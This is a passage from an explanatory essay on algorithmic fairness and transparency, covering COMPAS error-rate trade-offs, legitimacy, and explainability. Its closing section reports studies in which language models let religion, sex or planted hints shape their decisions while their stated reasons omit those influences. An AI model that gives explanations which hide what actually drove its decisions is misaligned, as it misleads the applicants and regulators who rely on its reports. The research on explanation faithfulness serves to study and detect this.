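| Wrongly flagged (40% of all flags) | 20 | 8 |
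| People who do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 20/50 = 40% | 8/80 = 10% |

A court could equalise the false positive rates at 10% only by letting either the false negative rates or the PPVs differ between the groups. If it kept the PPV at 0.6, the tool would have to miss 85% of the reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate. If the tool instead had an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 40% in both groups, 86% of the people it flagged in that group would reoffend, but only 60% in the other. Chouldechova did a similar calculation for the Broward data and found that, to bring the false positive rate for Black defendants down to the white rate while keeping the PPVs equal, the tool would have to miss around 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%.

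In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result about three conditions on scores that are probabilities. The first is that scores should be calibrated in the strict sense that, within each group, 30% of the people who score 0.3 go on to reoffend. The second is that people who do not reoffend should have the same average score in both groups. The third is that people who do reoffend should also have the same average score in both groups.

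A little algebra shows why these conditions conflict. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of its members who do not reoffend, and *y* the average score of those who do. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*. Rearranging gives *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). If *x* and *y* are the same for both groups, *p* must also be the same, unless *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means that every prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

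Neither proof depends on how the predictions are made, so the conflict would remain if judges replaced COMPAS with their own estimates. This undermines the idea that a better programmer could have made all the measures equal. The proofs would rule out fair decisions only if fairness required all these measures to be equal at once. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

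The arithmetic does not justify the disparity either, because it takes the base rates as given. ProPublica and Northpointe could only count arrests, and many offenders are never caught. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If 50 people in each of two groups of 100 committed new crimes, but police caught 40 of them in one group and 20 in the other, the recorded base rates would be 40% and 20% even though both groups reoffended at the same rate. Anyone who defends unequal error rates by citing unequal base rates still has to show that the difference in base rates is real, and a critic may then ask what caused it.

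### Do unequal error rates matter morally?

The best reason to care about false positive rates is their effect on the people wrongly flagged. Chouldechova imagines a policy that lengthens the sentence of everyone the tool flags. If the flag adds 12 months, Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve on average 12 × (0.45 − 0.23), or about two and a half months, more than white defendants who would not have reoffended. Her formula holds whatever caused the gap in false positive rates. That gap also persists among people with no prior record. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds of a wrong flag were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants.

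However, a group's false positive rate depends on who else is in the group. In the group of 100 people with a base rate of 50%, the tool wrongly flagged 20. If 150 obviously low-risk people joined and the tool correctly left them alone, the false positive rate would fall from 40% (20 in 50) to 10% (20 in 200). It is hard to see how the newcomers could have made the tool fairer to the original 100, whom it would treat exactly as before. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. He points out that describing a trade-off between this measure and calibration assumes that both capture something important.

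Hedden goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), arguing that none of the eleven statistical criteria he examines is necessary for fairness, except perhaps calibration. He imagines that each person holds a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and that an algorithm predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50%. The algorithm uses all the relevant information and treats everyone by the same rule, so it seems perfectly fair.

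Suppose these people are in two rooms of 20. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 60% chance and 10 have coins with a 40% chance. On average, 10 coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and the PPVs are 75% and 60%. If this algorithm is fair, unequal rates cannot by themselves make an algorithm unfair.

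In a summary of the coin case for general readers, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute introduces the reply that people are not coins. The reply has some merit. The number on a coin is that coin's own chance of landing heads, but a COMPAS score depends on what the police and courts recorded about other people with similar answers. A coin's chance of landing heads also doesn't rise because of how somebody treated its holder. Hedden's logical point still holds, but these differences make it much less likely that a disparity in a real court is as free of unfairness as the one between the rooms.

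Hellman, by contrast, argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that calibration and predictive parity concern what a judge ought to believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge ought to do. A judge who believes two defendants are equally risky must still decide how many innocent people to detain to catch one more offender. Hellman therefore prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. In the Broward data, the FPR was 1.6 times the FNR for Black defendants but only half the FNR for white defendants, so the tool erred towards suspicion of Black defendants and leniency towards white defendants.

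Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness itself, and Hedden accepts that a violated criterion may be some evidence of unfairness. Their clearest disagreement is therefore about calibration. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues against requiring calibration, because people don't think a lack of it amounts to unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring. But Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score of 7 meant a higher risk for one group than for another, a judge would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their race.

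Calibration is not enough to make a tool fair. A tool that gave every Black defendant a score of 0.51 and every white defendant a score of 0.39 would be perfectly calibrated on the Broward data, but it would judge people by race alone. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) proposes a weaker form of calibration, called spanning, that is compatible with equal error rates even when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect.

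### COMPAS without the disparity

Narayanan asks what people would think of COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Across all races, the tool wrongly flagged 1,282 of the 3,963 people who did not reoffend, or 32%. If that rate had been the same for every race, just as many people would have risked detention because of a wrong prediction.

Narayanan divides the objections into three kinds. People may object that the system treats some defendants worse than others, that the state gives no defendant what it owes them, or that the system causes wider harm. For example, jailing many people from one neighbourhood harms their families and neighbours, and a risk score may be a superficial fix that delays deeper reform. Equal error rates address only some objections of the first kind.

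Whether COMPAS predicts reoffending at all is a question of validity. In pairs of defendants where only one reoffended, ProPublica found that the reoffender had the higher risk category 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Northpointe's own study reported 68%, still below the 70% that the company described as typical of satisfactory accuracy. The flags were correct for 65% of defendants. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for about 55%, or about 64% with Barenstein's corrected base rate. But that prediction would not have separated higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones, whereas people with high COMPAS scores were 3.5 times as likely to reoffend as people with low ones. The scores contained some information, but perhaps not enough to justify jailing anyone. They were much worse for violent crime, since only 20% of the people flagged for it went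 on to commit a violent crime.

Validity and equality between groups are different properties. A court that flagged defendants by tossing a coin would have false positive and false negative rates of 50% for every race, so it would satisfy ProPublica's standard while predicting nothing. Narayanan suspects that some hiring software predicts little better than a coin toss. Journalists testing a video interview tool called Retorio found that it scored the same recording much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

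A tool can also make valid predictions about the wrong target. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an American health system that wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, but used an algorithm that predicted their future healthcare costs. Because Black patients cost less than equally sick patients of other races, the algorithm underestimated how much they would benefit. If the health system wanted to help the sickest people, it had chosen a bad proxy and could replace it. But it may really have wanted to cut costs, in which case the proxy was good and critics should object to the goal. COMPAS raises the same question, because a model trained to predict arrests partly predicts what the police will do.

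### Arbitrariness

A decision can be arbitrary because the decision-maker is inconsistent or because the rule has no good reason behind it, a distinction the chapter takes from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. A loan officer who refuses an applicant on Monday and accepts an identical one on Tuesday is inconsistent. This treats similar people differently, and it also affects autonomy because it makes it hard for people to plan their lives. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes is consistent, but his rule is arbitrary because shoe colour does not help a team win.

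Software largely prevents inconsistency because it applies the same rule every time. However, it does not improve a bad rule, and may apply it to more people. It can also apply a generally sensible rule to a case where an official would have seen that it made no sense. For example, in one American system for allocating home care, an assessor recorded that a patient had no foot problems because the patient was an amputee.

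A rule learned from data uses only factors that predict the outcome, but that may not be enough to justify it. In the chapter's example, a single supplier sells red shoes in small sizes and blue shoes in large ones, and runners with bigger feet are faster. The coach's rule of choosing runners by shoe color would then pick faster runners, and it would remain valid while the supplier kept the same stock. Many people would still find the rule foolish, or object to losing a place on the team because of it. They may want the factors behind a decision to have some causal connection with the outcome, or to be things for which a person is responsible. Many American states, for instance, limit how far car insurers may count events such as a death in the family against a customer, although they may help predict claims.

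American governments generally need a rational basis for their rules, but private companies have no general duty to be reasonable. In theory, a lender that selects customers by shoe colour should lose out to its competitors. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that people are still entitled to reasons when the stakes are high, because it is disrespectful to treat something so important to them carelessly. This seems right, and an applicant who was refused a loan could make this complaint without comparing herself with anyone of another sex or race.

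### Detention on a prediction

Even if COMPAS were valid, consistent, well reasoned and equally accurate for all races, a defendant could still object that the court was locking him up for something he had not done. Narayanan calls jailing people to prevent future offences, instead of punishing past ones, "precrime". Critics of precrime argue that the state should respect people as responsible agents who can choose not to commit a crime, and that precrime replaces rehabilitation with keeping people out of the way.

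Defenders of risk assessment can reply that judges already detain people before trial because they seem dangerous, so the choice is between good predictions and worse ones. Narayanan cites a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and others in which algorithmic predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. These figures strongly support using an algorithm in a system that will detain people anyway, but they don't establish how risky someone has to be before detention is justified.

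Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson tried to answer that by asking people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents regarded even short periods in jail as a grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. Their conclusion depends on weighing a detainee's loss in the same way as a victim's, which some people will reject. But if they are right, neither the improvements in accuracy now available nor equal error rates would justify pretrial detention based on risk scores.

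### Legitimacy

In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that people should settle whether an organisation may use an automated decision system at all before they discuss how it treats different groups. They argue that debating the distribution of benefits within a fundamentally unjust institution is at best a waste of time and at worst helps keep the institution going. They ask organisations that make important decisions about people to justify their systems in several ways, such as showing that the target of prediction serves goals everyone involved can accept, testing the system's accuracy in use, and giving people a way to get a different result. They ask much less of a bank that uses software to detect stolen credit cards, since American law usually limits a customer's loss to $50.

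Stone and Mittelstadt think this approach confuses legitimacy with other virtues. They ask what entitles the people who control a system to hold power over others who are free and equal to them. Suppose you are an excellent investor and a friend you care about wastes money. You would make better financial decisions than your friend, perhaps fairly and efficiently too, but that would not entitle you to take over your friend's bank account. By the same reasoning, a risk tool does not gain authority over defendants by being fair or accurate.

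Stone and Mittelstadt find the same confusion in other work. Waldman makes fairness a key requirement of legitimacy, and Calo and Citron argue that algorithms weaken the legitimacy of government agencies by undermining the expertise and efficiency that led legislators to give those agencies power. Stone and Mittelstadt treat fairness, expertise and efficiency as standards for how people should use power, or for what ends, rather than who should have it. They take this distinction from the philosopher Seth Lazar.

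Confusing legitimacy with public acceptance is a different mistake, because it replaces a moral question with a factual one. Social scientists often follow Max Weber in calling an institution legitimate when people believe it is, but the public regarded Enron, Wells Fargo and Volkswagen as upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect people to judge automated systems even less reliably, because these systems are often secret, look objective, and become so much a part of daily life that nobody thinks to question them. They still think research on public beliefs is useful, since activists can pressure a company that needs to be seen as legitimate.

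Barocas and his co-authors have a partial defence. A court that jails people on the basis of worthless predictions abuses its power even if a legislature authorised it to use them, so accuracy can be necessary for legitimacy without being sufficient. Stone and Mittelstadt concede something close to this when they allow that authority may come with conditions, and that a decision that breaks them is illegitimate. But Stone and Mittelstadt are right that meeting the conditions does not create the authority. This matters in practice because a company can make its model more accurate on its own but needs someone else's authorisation to influence who goes to jail.

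Stone and Mittelstadt consider three possible sources of authority. Consent works poorly when people have no real alternative, and a defendant cannot choose a court that doesn't use COMPAS. Public reason, the requirement that officials justify power in terms that all reasonable citizens could accept, suits constitutional principles better than details. Reasonable people will disagree, for example, about how many false positives to accept in order to avoid one false negative. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation, which gives citizens equal influence over such choices even if they never agree.

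The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that AI creates any new need for legitimation. As Stone and Mittelstadt report his argument, organisations use AI within systems that are already coercive, and AI doesn't make the coercion more pervasive. A court could detain people before it bought COMPAS, for example, and has no greater power to do so now. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that a new power relationship needs its own justification even if the amount of coercion stays the same, and that automation creates such a relationship whenever it changes who holds the power or what kind of power they hold. In their view, Northpointe acquired influence over pretrial detention that had previously belonged to the state.

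The reply is convincing where a vendor makes choices that amount to policy, such as which scores count as "high" risk. It is weaker where officials make those choices and treat the score as one piece of evidence among others, since courts have long heard outside experts without anyone expecting voters to authorise each one. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that powers which were legitimate before automation need no further authorisation, and accept that this may cover many lenders and employers. Himmelreich's doubt therefore applies most strongly to a bank that builds its own model to make the same kind of lending decision as before.

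### Is algorithmic fairness a category error?

Narayanan thinks that asking whether an algorithm is fair is close to a category error, the mistake of ascribing a property to something of the wrong kind, such as a colour to Tuesday. He argues that if the question is about the algorithm's statistical properties, the answer has little to do with harm or justice. The fairness of the whole system of decisions also depends on the institution, the officials and the people affected, so people cannot determine it by examining the algorithm.

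His best evidence comes from research on Kentucky, where a risk assessment tool benefited white defendants more than Black ones, although it was no more racially biased than the judges' own discretion had been. After the state introduced the tool, judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient in setting bail, while judges in more racially mixed urban areas changed less, a difference that an audit of the scores alone would have missed.

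Stinson discusses a different objection with almost the same name. Some engineers say that an algorithm cannot be biased because it is only mathematics. She agrees that alphabetical order in the abstract cannot be biased, but replies that computer scientists usually use "algorithm" to mean a set of rules for a particular task, and such rules can be unfair for that task. Her answer also counts against the strongest version of Narayanan's claim.

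In 2020, after the pandemic cancelled the exams that decide university places, British authorities assigned grades using a model that adjusted teachers' grades to fit each school's past results. If no pupil at a school had ever received an A*, the top grade, the model could not give one to anybody there, however good the pupil's record. Stinson blames the model, not the data or the general idea of using past results. Anyone who knew that the grades were meant to reflect individual achievement could see that the rule was unfair without studying how universities or exam boards work.

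Narayanan's claim is more persuasive as a warning about statistics than as a claim about algorithms. Comparing false positive rates between groups can't prove that a system is fair or unfair, but the comparison is still relevant. Narayanan seems to agree, since with Barocas and Hardt he has described fairness metrics as at best diagnostics that may reveal discrimination in the wider system, and that nobody should treat as constraints to satisfy. In another chapter of their textbook, *Relative notions of fairness*, they similarly use statistical criteria to highlight differences between groups, then consider separately why anyone should object to those differences.

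Diagnosis has led to some improvements. Amazon scrapped a system for screening job applications after finding it was biased against women, and a British police force changed a risk tool because of concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. Narayanan lists both among the few cases where a complaint of discrimination described the problem adequately and the organisation acted on it. An unexplained gap can also lead investigators to a fault unrelated to discrimination, such as a wrong target or bad records.

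A diagnostic has to be reliable, however, and auditors often calculate a gap from data on very few people. Suppose a tool's true false positive rate is 30% for every group, and an auditor has data on only ten non-reoffenders from a small group. There is a 15% chance that the tool will have flagged five or more of them, giving an apparent rate of at least 50%. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, therefore recommends statistical tests that take each group's size into account and can show when there is too little data to tell. He also warns against relying on results that look equal. A model may favour women on one factor and penalise them on another so that the effects cancel out, and the overall rates would then hide that it applies different standards to men and women.

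## Transparency: secrecy, complexity, strange reasons and missing justification

An auditor who finds a gap between groups will usually want to look inside the model for its cause. A refused applicant may want to look inside it too, even if they don't care about groups. Both might demand to "open the black box", but people who say this can want different things. In 2017, the computer scientist Ed Felten separated four of them in *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He first set aside algorithms that are merely inaccurate, because an analyst can fully understand such an algorithm and still see that its answers are wrong. The table applies his four cases to a refused loan.

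| Case | The applicant's complaint | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The bank knows how it decided and won't say | The information the bank is withholding |
| Complexity | The bank has disclosed the model, but nobody can follow it | A description simple enough to grasp |
| Unreasonableness | The rule is clear and predicts well, but makes no sense | An account of why the factor goes with repayment |
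| Injustice | The rule is clear, but seems wrong | A moral or legal case for the rule |

### Secrets and who benefits from them

Companies that withhold information may cite trade secrets or security, or may just prefer not to reveal it. Felten calls this an institutional or legal problem, not one with the algorithm. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, add that either a system's existence or how it works can be secret. Many consumers have never heard of the companies that score them, because those companies sell the scores to other businesses. Telling consumers that a score exists does not tell them how it is calculated.

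One of Felten's readers, jmorahan, replied that the algorithm may be partly to blame. Suppose people who wear green socks repay their loans more reliably, and a bank tells refused applicants that their socks were the wrong colour. Soon everybody will wear green socks to the bank, and the colour will no longer predict repayment. A bank that relies on socks therefore has a reason for secrecy. But applicants cannot manipulate every factor so easily. Selbst and Barocas point out that a person who changes her behaviour to improve her score, for example by paying off her debts, may really become more likely to repay. Fear of such manipulation, or gaming, is most justified when the factor was a weak basis for the decision anyway.

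In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that organisations choose much of the opacity around their systems, and that others accept their excuses too readily. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when an agent acting on behalf of a principal can pursue its own interests at the principal's expense. Cofone and Strandburg treat organisations that make important decisions as agents of the public, to varying degrees. An organisation that keeps its system opaque may sincerely worry about gaming or trade secrets, or it may be hiding a biased or careless model. Outsiders often need disclosure to find out which.

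Cofone and Strandburg propose releasing information in stages. The organisation first publishes its error rates, which applicants can't use to game the system and competitors can't use to copy it. If the errors differ greatly between groups, or are mostly of one type, the organisation must disclose more unless it can rebut a legal presumption in favour of disclosure. Later disclosures can vary with the audience, since an applicant, a regulator and a competitor would use different details. Cofone and Strandburg think that organisations can ordinarily reveal the characteristics of their training data and their main design choices, even when their fears about gaming or trade secrets are legitimate.

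Under this scheme the unfair bank would have to explain the gap between its lending rates for women and men. The silent bank, which gives no reasons, might have nothing to explain because it has no such gap. It is also debatable whether a private bank is the public's agent, since its managers answer to shareholders. But the suspicion about secrecy applies either way, because the bank is asking outsiders to trust a claim that it benefits from making.

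### Rules that nobody can grasp

Felten's second complaint, complexity, remains even when the bank has disclosed everything. He argues that somebody can always answer what-if questions about even a very complex model, such as what the result would have been if the applicant had earned another $1,000. People can therefore find out which changes would have altered one person's result, even when the model is too complex to understand as a whole.

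A reader objected that understanding the whole model matters, and that some models respond erratically to small changes. An applicant might learn what the model would do if she earned an extra $500, $1,000 or $1,500 and still not know what it would do if she earned an extra $501. She could not plan her finances around these answers, even though each one would be true.

Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that people cannot grasp them by inspection. Their minimum standard for understanding a model is being able to work out in one's head how it would respond to different inputs. Four mathematical properties affect how hard this is:

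- Linearity. If every extra $1,000 of income adds two points to a score, anyone can extrapolate.
- Monotonicity. If extra income always helps, though by varying amounts, people can at least predict the direction of the change.
- Continuity. If one extra dollar can suddenly move the score by 30 points, thinking in small steps no longer works.
- Dimensionality. People can picture how two or three variables interact, but not a hundred.

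Engineers can deal with inscrutability by building a simpler model, by approximating a complex model with a simpler one, or by listing the factors that mattered most in a particular decision. Selbst and Barocas warn that such lists work worst for the models that are hardest to understand. If 50 factors each contributed a little to a refusal, a list of four leaves out most of the explanation, and a list of all 50 is about as hard to follow as the model. People also tend to generalise from the reasons for one decision, although the model may treat a similar-looking applicant differently.

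Another of Felten's readers, Peter Leppik, thought the four cases left out validation. He argued that someone who understands why an algorithm decided as it did can notice when it handles an unusual case badly. Felten replied that accuracy does not necessarily require understanding, because engineers can estimate error rates statistically or build a system that switches to a simpler method when its errors increase. Leppik answered that this is not enough for airliners or nuclear reactors, where the first error may be a catastrophe. Felten's reply works better for loans, where a bank sees thousands of outcomes a year and can survive some mistakes.

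### Rules that can be stated but make no sense

To illustrate unreasonableness, Felten imagines a lender that considers the colour of applicants' socks. Impeccable studies support the rule by showing that sock colour correlates with default even after controlling for other factors, but many people would still find it unreasonable. Felten suggests that their complaint may be about the world, because people understand the algorithm, but nobody knows why sock colour and default are correlated.

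Selbst and Barocas call such rules nonintuitive. They give a real example from a study in which employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. A full description of the model would not make this link less puzzling. Similarly, the lender could publish the rule "green socks, add 12 points", and the applicant would find it easy to apply but still not know why it works.

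They argue that much of the debate about explainable AI overlooks this difference. People often want to see a model's rules so that they can judge whether the rules are justified, and they usually make this judgement by intuition. Intuition worked for a model that predicted complications from pneumonia and had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Anyone who knows about asthma could see that something was wrong. Patients with asthma did survive more often, but only because they came to hospital earlier and doctors treated them more urgently.

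Suppose the model had instead linked lower risk to skin cancer. Doctors would have no ready explanation for why this was true or false, so they could not tell whether it was a mistake or a discovery. People can also accept an intuitive explanation too easily. Researchers found that a model for telling wolves from huskies relied mainly on snow in the background, which seems natural because wolves live in snowy places. Selbst and Barocas admit that, while writing, they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and an explanation for huskies in snow would have sounded just as plausible.

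One remedy is to allow only factors that cause the outcome. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich, commenting on Felten's post, wanted high-stakes decisions to rest on causes because they are harder to fake and more likely to remain reliable when circumstances change. Those are good reasons, but causes can be as strange as correlations. If an experiment proved that wearing green socks makes people repay their loans, the bank could rely on the rule with more confidence but wouldn't understand it any better.

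Selbst and Barocas recommend asking how and why people built a model. An outsider needs to know the developers' goals and constraints, how these shaped the model, and how staff use its output. For example, a lender may want to minimise defaults, maximise profit or reach people other lenders ignore. It may automatically refuse everyone whose estimated risk of default is above 50%, or send applicants between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. Little of this is visible in the model, so the developers have to write it down.

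In Selbst and Barocas's hypothetical case, Black applicants sue a lender whose model uses social media data and refuses them disproportionately often. The engineer cannot say why the data predict default. If the law allowed only intuitive factors, the lender would lose. But its records might show that the engineers had tested the model with and without the data, and that including the data reduced the racial disparity. That would be a respectable reason for using the data, even though their connection with default would remain unexplained. Selbst and Barocas accept that some models will be hard to judge even with full records. Felten's puzzled applicant also asked why the factor works, and the records would show only why the lender uses it.

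### What disclosure leaves out

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, also wants records of the design process, but is more sceptical about publishing code and data. He argues that this is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding a system. Code does not record who set the requirements, what alternatives they considered or why they rejected them, and there are mathematical limits to what anyone can discover by analysing software. Outsiders can also learn a lot without seeing the code, by comparing a system's inputs and outputs with what happens afterwards. For example, ProPublica found the racial gap in COMPAS's false positives from scores and arrest records.

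Kroll adds that understanding does not guarantee accountability, because people with authority may fail to act on what they know. The Post Office prosecutions, for example, went ahead even though some insiders knew about the bugs.

Kroll goes further than Selbst and Barocas in denying that any system is wholly inscrutable. Whoever deploys a system has decided that it is fit for some purpose, and outsiders can ask for the evidence behind that decision. Aircraft software is complex too, yet its makers can give strong guarantees of safety. Kroll would call it malpractice for a company to apply a learning algorithm to data without considering what the result was for, and he would reject the excuse that nobody can understand machine learning.

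This is persuasive about what companies owe regulators, but it may not help an individual. Kroll argues that an individual right to an explanation does not remedy opacity, partly because it does nothing about unfairness between groups. That is true, but the woman with somebody else's missed payment in her file has an individual problem, not a group one. The bank could have records of excellent engineering and careful testing, and she would still find the mistake only if someone told her what had lowered her score.

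### Explanation and justification

In Felten's fourth case, the applicant understands the rule and thinks it is wrong. Kevin Werbach, another reader, doubted that this was a problem of explanation. If a company mistreats women and they perform worse there as a result, its hiring algorithm may learn to reject them. That is easy to explain, but the explanation does not make it acceptable. Felten agreed that asking why something happened is different from asking whether it is just, but said that people use the word "explanation" for both. Lawyers who say that a convicted person has a right to an explanation of the sentence want a rationale based on agreed principles, not an account of the judge's thinking.

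An explanation, in the narrower sense, is an account of what caused a decision, while a justification is an account of why the decision, or the rule behind it, is right or acceptable. Felten imagines a judge who is in a bad mood because their spouse has crashed the car. The mood may affect the sentence, but the judge will sincerely give legal reasons that do not mention it. Felten still thinks judges should have to give reasons, because this keeps them focused on the factors that are supposed to matter.

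The loan applicant can get an explanation for the refusal without a justification, or the reverse. A letter citing the missed payment gives the correct explanation but does not justify the decision, because the payment was not hers. A loan officer might instead refuse someone out of dislike and later point to debts that really were too high, which would justify the refusal without explaining it.

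*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) uses a similar distinction to criticise the principle that AI must be explicable. Robbins argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. Refusing a loan calls for an explanation even if a person does it, whereas many low-risk uses of AI need none. The catch is that an explanation is only useful to people who already know which considerations are acceptable. Robbins argues that people who know this could write the rules by hand instead of using machine learning.

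Robbins's last step goes too far. A bank may know that income and debt are acceptable considerations and that skin colour is not, without knowing how much weight to give income and debt. It can learn the weights from data. But Robbins is right that a list of factors doesn't justify a decision until somebody has judged whether those factors are acceptable.

### Do people expect too much of machines?

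Felten observed that the alternative to an algorithm is a human brain, which he considered less transparent. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque AI may be applying a double standard. A loan officer may be swayed by an applicant's clothes within seconds and then, without realising it, invent a respectable reason that society generally accepts. Yet a House of Lords committee declared in 2018 that nobody should deploy AI that substantially affects a person's life unless it can fully and satisfactorily explain its decisions, even if this delays the use of neural networks.

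Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three levels at which behaviour can be explained. The physical level concerns matter and forces, the design level concerns how parts work together, and the intentional level concerns beliefs and goals. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a home, we can explain her behaviour well without mentioning brain cells. They think that software which makes practical decisions should provide explanations of roughly this kind, and that describing a neural network's internal weights would usually be unhelpful. They support a right to an explanation but dispute what it should contain.

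In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reconstructs the argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want it to be more transparent. Hill rejects the argument, though his version is stronger than some of what Zerilli and colleagues write, since they say they are inclined to join the calls for greater transparency.

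The second premise looks weak. If loan officers hide their real motives, perhaps they should explain themselves better too. A single model may also replace thousands of officers, so one hidden flaw would affect every applicant. And software is easier to examine, since a bank can resubmit an application with only the age changed, whereas an officer would remember the first one. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations. But some of the demand for a higher standard may rest on a mistake. Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people worry more about algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions.

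*Explaining machine learning decisions*, a later paper by Zerilli, argues that an explanation can often help people assess a decision even if it is incomplete and does not describe the system's real calculations. To do this, the explanation has to be in terms of something like beliefs and goals, and it has to track how the system behaves. Language models can easily produce explanations in those terms, so researchers have been testing whether the explanations track how the models behave.

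### When a language model gives its reasons

A bank that uses a language model to assess an application can also ask it for reasons. Researchers call those reasons faithful if they reflect what actually produced the decision. Plausible reasons may not be faithful, just as a judge's written reasons may omit a bad mood that affected the ruling. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), for example, found that language models slightly favoured women when they had to choose between immigration applicants, although the models' written answers were that gender should not influence such decisions. Those answers described how officials should decide and did not reliably indicate how the models would choose.

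Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such hidden influences in seven models that made decisions about loans, job interviews and university admissions. They had a language model suggest factors that might matter, then create two versions of each application that differed in one factor. They counted a factor as a hidden influence if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions and the tested model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

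In one test, Arcuschin and colleagues added a sentence about religion to 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, which is about 90 extra approvals. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed. In one pair, it called a debt-to-income ratio insurmountable when it refused the application, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved. Several models also favoured women or applicants with Black-sounding names for interviews, by roughly three to five points, without saying so. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift and leave open whether each one is unfair. In most of the combinations of model and factor that did not count as hidden influences, the factor affected the decisions and the model mentioned it.

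Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Richard Young (2026) gave 12 such models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed support for a wrong answer, and examined the 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint. In more than half of these cases, the final answer did not acknowledge the hint's influence, although the intermediate reasoning often did. In 11.8% of cases, neither did. A lender that sends applicants only the final answer may therefore leave out an influence on the decision that appears in its own logs.

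The percentages depend on how researchers define an acknowledgement. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that one automated method judged 69.7% of responses faithful and another 82.6%. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises the more basic problem that asking a model to explain its decision may change that decision.

The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer to predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, to make judgements such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer about a similar patient, with and without seeing its explanation. If *a* is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and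 *b* their accuracy with it, the score is

(*b* − *a*)/(1 − *a*)

This score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation produced. For example, if accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, the score would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

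These findings are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues. An explanation that mentions income and debt will predict most loan decisions, even if it omits a preference about religion that changes a few decisions in every hundred. A regulator looking for discrimination may care more about that omission than about the rest of the explanation.

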